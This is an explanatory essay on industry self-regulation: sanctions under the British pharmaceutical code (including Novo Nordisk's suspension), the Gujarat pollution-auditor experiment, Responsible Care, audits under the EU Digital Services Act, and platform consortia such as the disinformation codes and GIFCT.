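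The charges were tiny compared with marketing budgets. American drug companies spent about 9 per cent of their sales revenue on promotion in 2010. If companies in Britain spent the same share, they paid 57 cents in charges for every €1,000 of promotion. The charges are meant to cover the cost of handling complaints, though, and the PMCPA says they are "not fines". The ABPI's member companies, which pay the charges when they breach the code, approve the amounts at a general meeting. The basic charge stayed at £3,500 from 2015 to 2023.

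The number of breach rulings fell in both countries over the nine years, but that doesn't show that the sanctions were working. In Sweden, rulings fell by 23 per cent while the amount of promotional material companies submitted for checking fell by 41 per cent, so rulings rose by about 30 per cent relative to the material submitted.

Zetterqvist and colleagues concluded that self-regulation had failed to deter frequent and sometimes serious misconduct. They recommended larger fines, more publicity, more monitoring and more checking of advertisements before publication. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* (Lexchin, 2023), which examined complaints from 2012 to 2021, was similarly critical of Canada's codes.

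Corrective statements may be the most neglected sanction. They reduce the gain from a misleading claim, because the doctors who believed it learn that it was wrong. Sweden's adjudicators could require them but never did in the nine years, and the British authority required them only twice.

The share of British cases with at least one breach fell from 74 per cent for complaints made in 2022 to 58 per cent for those made in 2024, which could mean better conduct or weaker complaints. But twelve companies breached Clause 2 in the 2024 cases, and five of them (AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Novo Nordisk and Pfizer) were among the seven worst repeat offenders from 2004 to 2012.

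### Novo Nordisk's weight-loss courses

In June 2021 a person claiming to be a health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post advertising a free course on setting up a weight management service. A training company ran the course, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, paid for it.

According to PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*, Novo Nordisk had agreed to sponsor up to 13,000 health professionals to take a course at £13.70 each, or about £178,000 in total. The money also paid for a document, normally priced at £79, that allowed people who took the course, such as pharmacists, to supply Saxenda without a prescription for each patient. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the course and 599 had activated the document.

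Novo Nordisk said it had kept the course at arm's length and only checked the slides for accuracy. But under their contract, the training company would give Novo Nordisk the names of people to follow up. The webinar had a 21-slide section on Saxenda and how it works, while other drugs appeared on only two slides in the whole presentation. One slide was headed "Pricing and Potential Profit".

Novo Nordisk at first denied every allegation and called the complaint defamatory. It also had legal advice that paying for the document was allowed. A penalty cannot deter a company that believes it is following the rules. But at its appeal, Novo Nordisk admitted that the webinar would not have complied with the code if the company had created it. The appeal board concluded that the company had knowingly paid for a disguised promotional campaign. The board was also worried about patients because the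 training was heavily biased towards one drug.

In September 2022 the appeal board reprimanded Novo Nordisk and reported it to the ABPI's board. Most ABPI board members wanted to suspend the company immediately, but suspension needs a 75 per cent majority, so the board ordered an audit first. The audit did not reassure the board, and in March 2023 it suspended the company for two years. This was nearly 21 months after the complaint and more than a year after the sponsorship had been due to end.

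The charges were small even in this case. The PMCPA found eight breaches, and Novo Nordisk appealed unsuccessfully against six of them. If each breach had counted as a separate matter, the charges, excluding the cost of the audits, would have been £79,000 at the rates of the time, less than half the budget for the courses.

Suspension hurt Novo Nordisk's influence more than its finances. The ABPI removed the company from all its groups, including the board, and stopped giving it information and briefings. Novo Nordisk could still sell its drugs, and in September 2023 it became Europe's most valuable listed company. But it had to submit its marketing materials for checking before use and undergo two more audits. It also had to send the ABPI's board quarterly updates, a requirement that pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension* calls unusual.

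A year into the suspension, the ABPI's board still doubted whether Novo Nordisk's global management was taking the case seriously enough. During the suspension, the company admitted that it had failed to disclose payments of almost £8 million to the healthcare sector. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*, the company blamed human error, and the appeal board did not order another audit because one was already due. The admission shows that the company's controls had been poor, but also that it was now reporting its own failures.

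In March 2025 the ABPI's board voted unanimously to restore full membership, citing major reforms to the company's culture and procedures. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group after ‘sustained improvements’* reported that the audit details are confidential, so outsiders have to take much of the board's account on trust.

### What American prosecutors recovered

Drug companies have paid far larger sums in the United States, though not under PhRMA's code. That code has existed since 2002, but *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* notes that it has no significant sanctions. Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in 2009 and GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK) $3 billion in 2012, both in settlements with prosecutors.

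From January 2009 to September 2012, the Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion in whistleblower cases under the False Claims Act. Zetterqvist and colleagues calculate that this was 0.8 per cent of American prescription drug sales, a share more than 150 times that of charges in Britain and nearly 60 times that in Sweden. Part of the money repaid the government for its losses, so the American figure is not purely a penalty.

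Even these sums equalled only about 9 per cent of what the American industry spent on promotion. Some commentators thought the penalties were too low, because they had no lasting effect on share prices, while others said they threatened to cripple drug companies. The share prices support the first view, since investors should have valued the companies less if they had expected the penalties to end a profitable way of selling drugs.

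The comparison shows how far an industry's own charges can fall below what a state recovers. It doesn't show that American marketing became more honest than British marketing, because there is no comparable count of American breaches. An association would struggle to impose penalties as large as a state's. Apart from the antitrust problem, a company can avoid punishment by leaving the association, as Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*.

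### Expulsion and who joins

The threat of expulsion can affect which companies join. Suppose membership of a chemical industry scheme is worth £1 million a year to any company, because customers and courts treat it as a sign of care. Following the code costs a clean company £300,000 and a dirty one £3 million. If the association never expels anyone, both companies join, and the dirty one ignores the code. If the association reliably expels companies that ignore the code, the dirty one has no reason to join, while the clean one still gains £700,000.

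Lenox and Nash tested this idea in 2003 by comparing four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Responsible Care expelled nobody in its first decade, and Lenox reports that dirtier companies tended to join it.

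The result fits the theory, but with only four programmes, coin tosses would produce the same match one time in sixteen. Lenox describes the link with expulsion as speculation.

Even if the link is real, expulsion may improve the membership more than it improves the industry. A dirty company that stays out goes on polluting, although it cannot use the scheme's name to look responsible. Expelling a member also means that the code no longer binds the company that most needs it.

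The ABPI avoided this problem by separating membership from the code. During its suspension, Novo Nordisk lost the benefits of membership but remained subject to the code and the PMCPA, with more supervision than before. The ABPI's board considered expulsion but kept it as an option for later, reasoning that self-regulation should be able to bring companies back into compliance.

Trade associations have a financial reason to avoid severe sanctions, because they depend on members' fees. The largest British drug companies pay up to £48,000 a year towards the PMCPA, on top of their ABPI subscriptions. The Novo Nordisk case was only the eighth time in four decades that the ABPI's board had imposed a sanction this severe, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk industry membership reinstated*.

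The ABPI can threaten expulsion more safely than most associations because an expelled company would still answer to the medicines regulator. Where there is no such regulator, expelling a serious offender may leave nobody to supervise it, but letting the offender keep the association's label misleads the public.

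## Audits: when outside checks change conduct

Because complaints miss many breaches, some schemes also check their members directly.

Suppose a paint factory promises to keep solvent out of a river. In a self-report, the factory's manager tests the wastewater and sends the result to the trade association. In a peer review, engineers from other paint companies inspect the factory, as nuclear operators inspect one another through INPO. In an outside assessment, an independent expert visits, decides for herself what to examine and what is good enough, and gives an opinion. In an audit, an outsider checks the factory against criteria set in advance, such as a maximum amount of solvent per litre.

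An audit's value depends on how it is set up. If a factory picks and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports bad news may lose the work. The criteria can cover results, such as the amount of solvent in the water, or procedures, such as whether the factory has a written plan for reducing it. An auditor who can take her own samples learns more than one who only reads the factory's records. Publishing the report lets customers and neighbours react, but it can also make auditors more tactful, as happened with INPO's inspectors when the whole industry could read their reports. The factory has little reason to fear an audit if a bad result has no consequences.

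### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

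Nobody trusted the audit results, however. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review and did not act on them, so industry went to court to abolish the audits.

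Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- They sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
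- In the second year they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at plants under both systems. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, compares their results with the auditors'.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks |
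|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, as the gap between auditors and engineers shrank from 29 percentage points to 5. The old system had been worst on airborne particles, where auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the limit, compared with 59 per cent for the engineers. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

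Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the new arrangements and not just from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

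The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or disconnected the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

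The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment would work alone. The researchers suspect the parts depend on each other, since a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped in their own right. Audits under the new system cost almost twice as much as plants had been paying, a difference of only about $420 per plant.

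The regulator wrote random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks into its audit scheme in 2015, according to 3ie, a research organisation that supported the study.

### Responsible Care before outside certification

In the early years of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, each company assessed its own progress annually and its chief executive signed the result. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the trade association described its approach to laggards as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

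King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They took toxic emissions from reports required by US law, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies tended to join the program, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

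A second test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Still, neither test found any sign that the programme helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during those years, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while falling behind its competitors.

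Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, correcting for the selection effect. They estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at the plants studied was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of reductions. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some tests. It is therefore more certain that membership did not reduce pollution than how much it increased it.

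King and Lenox suggest that membership in a clean-up programme worked like insurance, because a company facing a lawsuit or a public outcry could cite it as proof of care. Managers who feel less outside pressure may then spend less on reducing pollution, so joining the programme could increase pollution.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that membership made accidents less likely. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. Companies may therefore follow good safety advice even when nobody checks.

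### Responsible Care after outside certification

The trade association introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not check emissions or whether a plant obeyed the law. By 2002 the programme had also lost much of its purpose because, according to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

That year the association announced an overhaul. When King and Lenox's findings attracted attention, the association's vice president replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and accredited firms audited members' headquarters and plants. Members had to complete the first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. King has written in an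 article for Tuck School of Business that a federal government report credited his research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

Later studies found little sign that certification improved conduct. Vidovic and colleagues found no effect on emissions in data from 1996 to 2010. Li and colleagues studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The two studies shared two researchers and used similar methods, so they are not fully independent. These results don't rule out a small effect, but a large improvement should have shown up.

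The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. The paint factory could set a goal of cutting solvent by 1 per cent in three years, put a manager in charge, record the results and keep its certificate. A competitor outside the programme might cut solvent by 20 per cent in the same period.

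Audits of management systems have done better elsewhere. The chemical industry modelled its Responsible Care certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies, which they consider the most systematic, that found facilities with ISO 14001 certificates cut pollution more than those without. A third study found no link between the certificate and lower emissions. Weak criteria may therefore only partly explain Responsible Care's poorer results. American law had also come to require much of what the programme asked for, which left less for its auditors to add.

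### Private reviews of online platforms

Companies, human rights groups, academics and investors founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 to set principles for how internet companies respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. A member company chooses an assessor from a list the initiative has approved. The initiative's board, which includes company representatives, reads the assessor's report and decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles. The public gets only a summary of the results.

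A good-faith test is easy to pass, because a company can try sincerely and still hand over data it should have protected. But governments often forbid companies to discuss the demands they receive, so a confidential review may uncover more than a public one could.

Technology companies founded the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership in 2021 to deal with harmful content and conduct. In its first round of reviews, published in 2022, companies rated their own practices. The partnership combined the ratings, so the results could help companies learn from one another, but users could not see how any one company had done or compare platforms.

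### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of these services in August 2026. Each company on the list must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the auditor's report. If the auditor finds problems, the report must recommend how to fix them, and the company must publish a response.

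The company chooses and pays its auditor, as under Gujarat's old system. The big accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Even so, Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff, reports adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services. In the second round, content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

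Auditors were much more lenient on the law's broadest duties, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to public health or civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on these duties in the first round. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion on some of these duties because the Commission was already investigating.

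EY left out 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, so readers learned least about the areas where regulators suspected a breach. An auditors' industry group had recommended such omissions, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, sees no legal basis for the omissions.

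X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions even on the duties the Commission was investigating. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected the risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not provide it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round, X hired BDO, which belonged to the industry group and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

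Changing auditors can be legitimate. Some other EU audit rules require companies to do it regularly so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients, and AliExpress also changed its auditor. FTI's report may have been harsher partly because X complied less than other platforms. But an auditor who watched this happen could reasonably conclude that a critical report may lead the client to replace it. In Gujarat's new system, a plant could not dismiss its auditor.

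### Do audits only check paperwork?

Critics of the platform audits say the auditors check documents and procedures instead of finding out what happens to users. Holznagel's reading of the first reports supports them. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the law's wording as its criteria and added the company's own definitions of vague terms. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on what the law meant. For example, the law requires Facebook to act "without undue delay" on users' complaints, which the company had defined as 72 hours. EY did not question any of these definitions in its report.

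This approach can miss failures that an ordinary user would notice. The law requires large platforms to let people choose a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice, so users had to keep making it. EY did not mention the problem in its reports. In its audit of YouTube, EY also declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", which include the software that recommends videos.

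Audits have also been weak on simpler duties. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined audit reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. These practices should be easier to check than a risk to civic debate, because an auditor can compare published figures with the company's own records.

In the platform auditors' defence, nobody has agreed how much a platform must reduce a risk to civic debate, whereas Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and a measuring instrument. The Commission asks auditors to analyse whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but Holznagel concedes that most of the detailed instructions in its rules concern procedures.

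A platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. TikTok launched a rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app without this assessment and later withdrew the programme from the EU. At least three of the first audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal rules on when to carry out such an assessment. But the auditors did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one. To do so, they would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact.

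Auditors could use more direct tests. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses sampling and legal analysis of content as methods for these audits. An auditor could draw 1,000 random posts that users had reported as illegal, ask lawyers to judge each one, and count how often the platform had decided differently. The auditor could also submit reports of its own and time the responses, which Holznagel says happened under an earlier German law. These tests would measure what the platform does, though they would cost more than reading its policies and the lawyers would sometimes disagree.

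Even a cautious audit can reveal useful details. EY's report disclosed that Facebook's threshold for suspending users who frequently post illegal content began at seven violations in a year, and that the first penalty was a 24-hour block within the country or region concerned. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, a criticism he could not have made without the report. However, Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their publication built an AI search tool to help people use them. Readers still have to take most of the auditors' favourable opinions on trust, because the law does not provide for random re-checks like those in Gujarat.

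## Membership and exit: why platform consortia held or fell apart

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo audits, but they can leave a voluntary code whenever they choose. The strength of a voluntary code depends on its membership, and members stay only if they would lose something by leaving.

A code can cover a much smaller share of an industry's activity than of its firms. If four of five social networks sign a code but the fifth carries 60 per cent of all posts, the code covers only 40 per cent of posts. Coverage can also shrink without any network leaving, because a propagandist whose videos the four signatories keep removing will post more on the fifth network.

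Some companies give up much more than others by leaving a self-regulatory body. A nuclear operator that left INPO would probably lose its insurance, while Northern & Shell gave up very little when it left the Press Complaints Commission.

### What one departure does

Suppose five platforms agree to hire moderators to remove fraudulent advertisements, which costs each platform 5 million a year. As fraud declines, people trust online advertisements a little more on every platform, so each platform that removes fraud adds 2 million to each of the five platforms' profits, including its own. A platform that acts alone spends 5 million to earn 2 million. If all five act, each spends 5 million and earns 10 million.

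| Platforms that hire moderators | Net gain to each of them (millions) | Net gain to each of the others (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The first platform to leave raises its own gain from 5 million to 8 million and costs each of the other four 2 million. Those four are still better off than with no agreement, so the agreement can survive one departure. After a third departure, the remaining two lose money and would do better to abandon the agreement.

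The usual free-rider problem gives every platform a reason to leave from the start, because a platform that leaves gains 3 million whatever the others do. The others could threaten to quit too, which would eliminate that gain, but each would lose 3 million by quitting, so they might not follow through.

The agreement is stable if leaving costs a platform more than 3 million. An outside authority could impose that cost, or members could share a benefit that a platform loses when it leaves. If the five also built fraud-detection software that saved each member 4 million a year, a platform that left would gain 3 million and lose 4 million.

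Since Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, the company has left two joint bodies, lost its place in a third and sued the organisers of a fourth.

### The EU's code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, along with advertising trade bodies. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to close fake accounts, label political advertisements and stop disinformation sites from earning advertising money. The European Commission had pressed for the code but could not penalise a company for breaking it.

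This was an odd subject for self-regulation by the EU's earlier standards. Cave and Marsden (2008), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet*, quote a 2003 agreement between the EU's institutions, since replaced, that ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation where "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Decisions about false claims before an election affect both. But many people would trust a government even less than a company to decide which political claims are false.

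When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the companies shared no definitions or measures of progress, so nobody could compare them. A much longer version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The big platforms agreed to report every six months, but each company still chose which commitments to accept.

Twitter's first report under the new version had so little data that the Commission publicly criticised it. Twitter left the code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied, "You can run but you can't hide", because the Digital Services Act would bind the company from that August. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, both of which the code also covers.

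Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed after Twitter left, although its exit could have set off a chain of departures. But Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park examined the platforms' first reports under the 2022 code and found that the platforms had complied only in part. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, reached a similar conclusion about the reports for early 2024.

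In a third study, the company TrustLab searched six platforms for disinformation in Poland, Slovakia and Spain in 2023 and found the highest proportion on X. This doesn't show that leaving the code made X worse, because X had also dismissed much of its staff. A company that is losing interest in moderation is more likely both to leave a code and to carry more disinformation.

In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators agreed to turn the code into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, starting in July. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors must now check whether a platform keeps the commitments it has accepted. The Commission may also count a platform's unexplained refusal to take part against it when judging whether it has broken the law.

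The conversion discouraged companies from leaving the code, but also from making commitments under it. A company could avoid an awkward audit finding by staying in and accepting fewer commitments, and several did this before the change took effect. Democracy Reporting International, a research and campaign group in Berlin, calculated that the big platforms had cut their commitments by about 31 per cent since 2022. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

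Some of the dropped commitments may never have suited the service that made them, and a shorter audited list could be worth more than a longer unaudited one. But a membership list would not show the cuts, because all the big platforms except X were still signatories, even though they had committed to less.

### An expulsion in Australia

DIGI, a trade association for technology companies, launched its Australian code on disinformation and misinformation in February 2021 at the government's request. Unlike the EU's code in its voluntary years, the Australian code has a committee of independent members that rules on complaints and can remove a company from the code.

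The committee used that power against X in November 2023. Before a referendum that October on an Indigenous advisory body, X had removed the option to report political posts as misleading, though the code requires signatories to give users a way to report misinformation. Reset.Tech Australia, a campaign group, complained, and X did not cooperate with the committee. The committee found a serious breach and withdrew X's signatory status.

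Removing X protected the code's reputation, since X could no longer present itself as a member. It probably did X almost no harm, because Australia's communications regulator had no power to enforce the code against members or anyone else. The government proposed a law to give the regulator such powers, but abandoned it in November 2024 for lack of support in the Senate. Critics feared the bill would restrict lawful speech, a risk that makes disinformation awkward for any government to regulate.

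X left the European code voluntarily and was expelled from the Australian one. In Europe, a regulator could still fine it.

### A shared database of terrorist content

Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) lose access to its shared database if they leave. According to GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*, the four founding companies launched the database in December 2016, six months before they set up the forum.

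The database contains hashes, or digital fingerprints. When a video service finds a film of a terrorist killing, its software turns the file into a string of numbers that nobody can turn back into the film. If the film meets the forum's criteria, the service adds the hash to the database with labels describing the content. When someone later uploads the same film to a file-sharing site that is also a member, the site's software calculates the hash, finds the match and sends the film to a human reviewer. The site then applies its own rules and may leave the film up, for instance because a news programme is showing part of it. The companies do not exchange information about users.

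At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The difference probably reflects altered copies, since people crop or re-edit videos to get them past the software. One killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers filmed in 2022, accounts for nearly 120,000 of the hashes.

The forum also coordinates its members' response to attacks. If a killer streams an attack live, for example, the forum's board can declare an incident, which lets members add hashes of the footage immediately. The forum used its incident procedures 14 times in 2025.

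GIFCT (2026) reports that membership has grown from four companies in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025 and 44 by November 2026. TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic joined in 2025, and GIFCT's *Membership* page now also lists Bluesky and Spotify. X, a founding member, left in 2025. The forum said X did so to focus on its own safety work. The database remained just as useful to smaller companies, which could not compile one like it themselves. It was probably less useful to X, which is large enough to run its own detection.

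Growth in membership overstates the growth in coverage. The forum counts Meta, Facebook and Instagram as separate members, and likewise Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub. Its latest annual report names 23 members that use the database or are preparing to, and TikTok and Snap are not among them. The database held about 390,000 distinct items in 2023 (GIFCT, 2024) and grew by less than 5 per cent over the next two years, while membership grew by more than half. Members also delete old hashes, so they added more material than the net increase.

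The forum's own advisers have made some of these criticisms. The GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee's *Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) notes that many new members were subsidiaries and that the newcomers did not host much terrorist material. Many of the riskier platforms may not want to join.

The entry requirements may also put some companies off. An applicant must ban terrorist activity in its public rules, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. The committee proposed criteria that companies with fewer resources could meet. Easier criteria would bring in more of the platforms terrorists use to post, but they would also let companies that had done less to earn the forum's reputation benefit from it. The forum has so far preferred to help applicants reach the existing standard, and three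 companies published their first transparency reports in 2025 with its help.

GIFCT's founders have kept control. Its *Governance* page describes a board of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube plus up to two companies that the members elect each year, currently Discord and Twitch. GIFCT is adding another elected seat. The advisory committee had twenty members from governments, international organisations and civil society, but the board could reject its advice if it gave reasons. The board has defended this arrangement as a way to keep GIFCT focused on its core mission. In November 2026 GIFCT announced a new advisory council.

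Outsiders also cannot check the database, since only the forum and members that have signed an agreement have access. If one company mistakes a human rights group's record of a massacre for propaganda and adds its hash, several other platforms could remove the record too. Human review should catch some of these mistakes. Members can also report whether they agree with a hash. Most of this feedback has been favourable, but it covered only about 2 per cent of hashes by the end of 2025.

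The founders also defined terrorism narrowly at first, and the database covered only groups on a United Nations list concerned with al-Qaeda and Islamic State. That left out the white supremacist who streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The forum widened its criteria that year to include attackers who film their violence, and after 2021 it added written manifestos.

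The database has lasted and most members have stayed, but the forum's figures measure activity and don't show how much less terrorist material people see as a result.

### What competitors may agree on

Competitors who write rules together risk breaking antitrust law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination . . . , or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid almost any agreement, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

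Under US antitrust law, public safety does not count as a benefit to competition. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that the Sherman Act did not allow the society to argue that competition itself was harmful. In 1986 the court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to patients' insurers, although the dentists said they were protecting patients.

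Antitrust law treats a shared technical standard more leniently when companies are free to ignore it. The legal risk grows when members agree on how much to sell or whom to deal with, and when they punish those who disagree.

By 1982, American television stations had followed a National Association of Broadcasters code for 30 years. The code limited the minutes of advertising in each hour and prohibited advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. Shorter breaks benefited viewers and perhaps the stations too. If a station sells 20 slots an hour for $1,000 each, it earns $20,000. If every station sells 24 slots and the price falls to $800, each earns $19,200. But if only one station broke the limit, it could sell its four extra slots for nearly $1,000 each, so the stations needed a common rule to keep the price up.

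The Justice Department sued in 1979. In March 1982 a federal judge ruled that the restriction on two-product commercials was illegal in itself, because it forced some advertisers to buy more time than they wanted. He left the limits on advertising minutes for trial. The association suspended its advertising rules before any trial, then agreed to a settlement that ended them, and in January 1983 it dropped the rest of the code.

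Congress restored some of the protection by law in 1990, when it limited advertising during children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends. A legislature can impose a limit that competitors are not allowed to agree on among themselves.

### The advertisers' alliance

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association for companies that buy advertising, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in June 2019. Its purpose was "brand safety", which means keeping a company's advertisements away from content that could damage its reputation. Software places most online advertisements in a fraction of a second, so a shoe company may not learn that its advertisement is running beside a terrorist video until a newspaper reports it.

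Each advertiser and website had its own vocabulary for such content. The Alliance adapted a common list of categories that American advertising agencies had drawn up in 2018, covering subjects such as piracy and spam. For each category, a "floor" described material that no advertiser should support. Above the floor, the list graded content as low, medium or high risk, and the Alliance left each advertiser to decide what to avoid. An airline, for example, might avoid news about plane crashes that a clothing company might accept.

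The floor became controversial when it extended beyond crime and terrorism. It already included harmful treatment of "debated sensitive social issues", and in June 2022 the Alliance added misinformation. Advertisers can be fairly sure that their customers dislike terrorism, but customers disagree about which political claims are misleading.

In July 2024 *GARM's Harm*, a report by the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee, concluded that the Alliance's conduct was "likely illegal under the antitrust laws". On 6 August, weeks after announcing that it was rejoining the Alliance, X sued the WFA and several advertisers. It alleged that they had used the Alliance to organise a boycott that cost it billions of dollars after Musk bought the company.

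Two days later the WFA said it would halt the Alliance's activities because it could not afford to fight the lawsuit (Webster 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). It formally closed the Alliance on 9 August.

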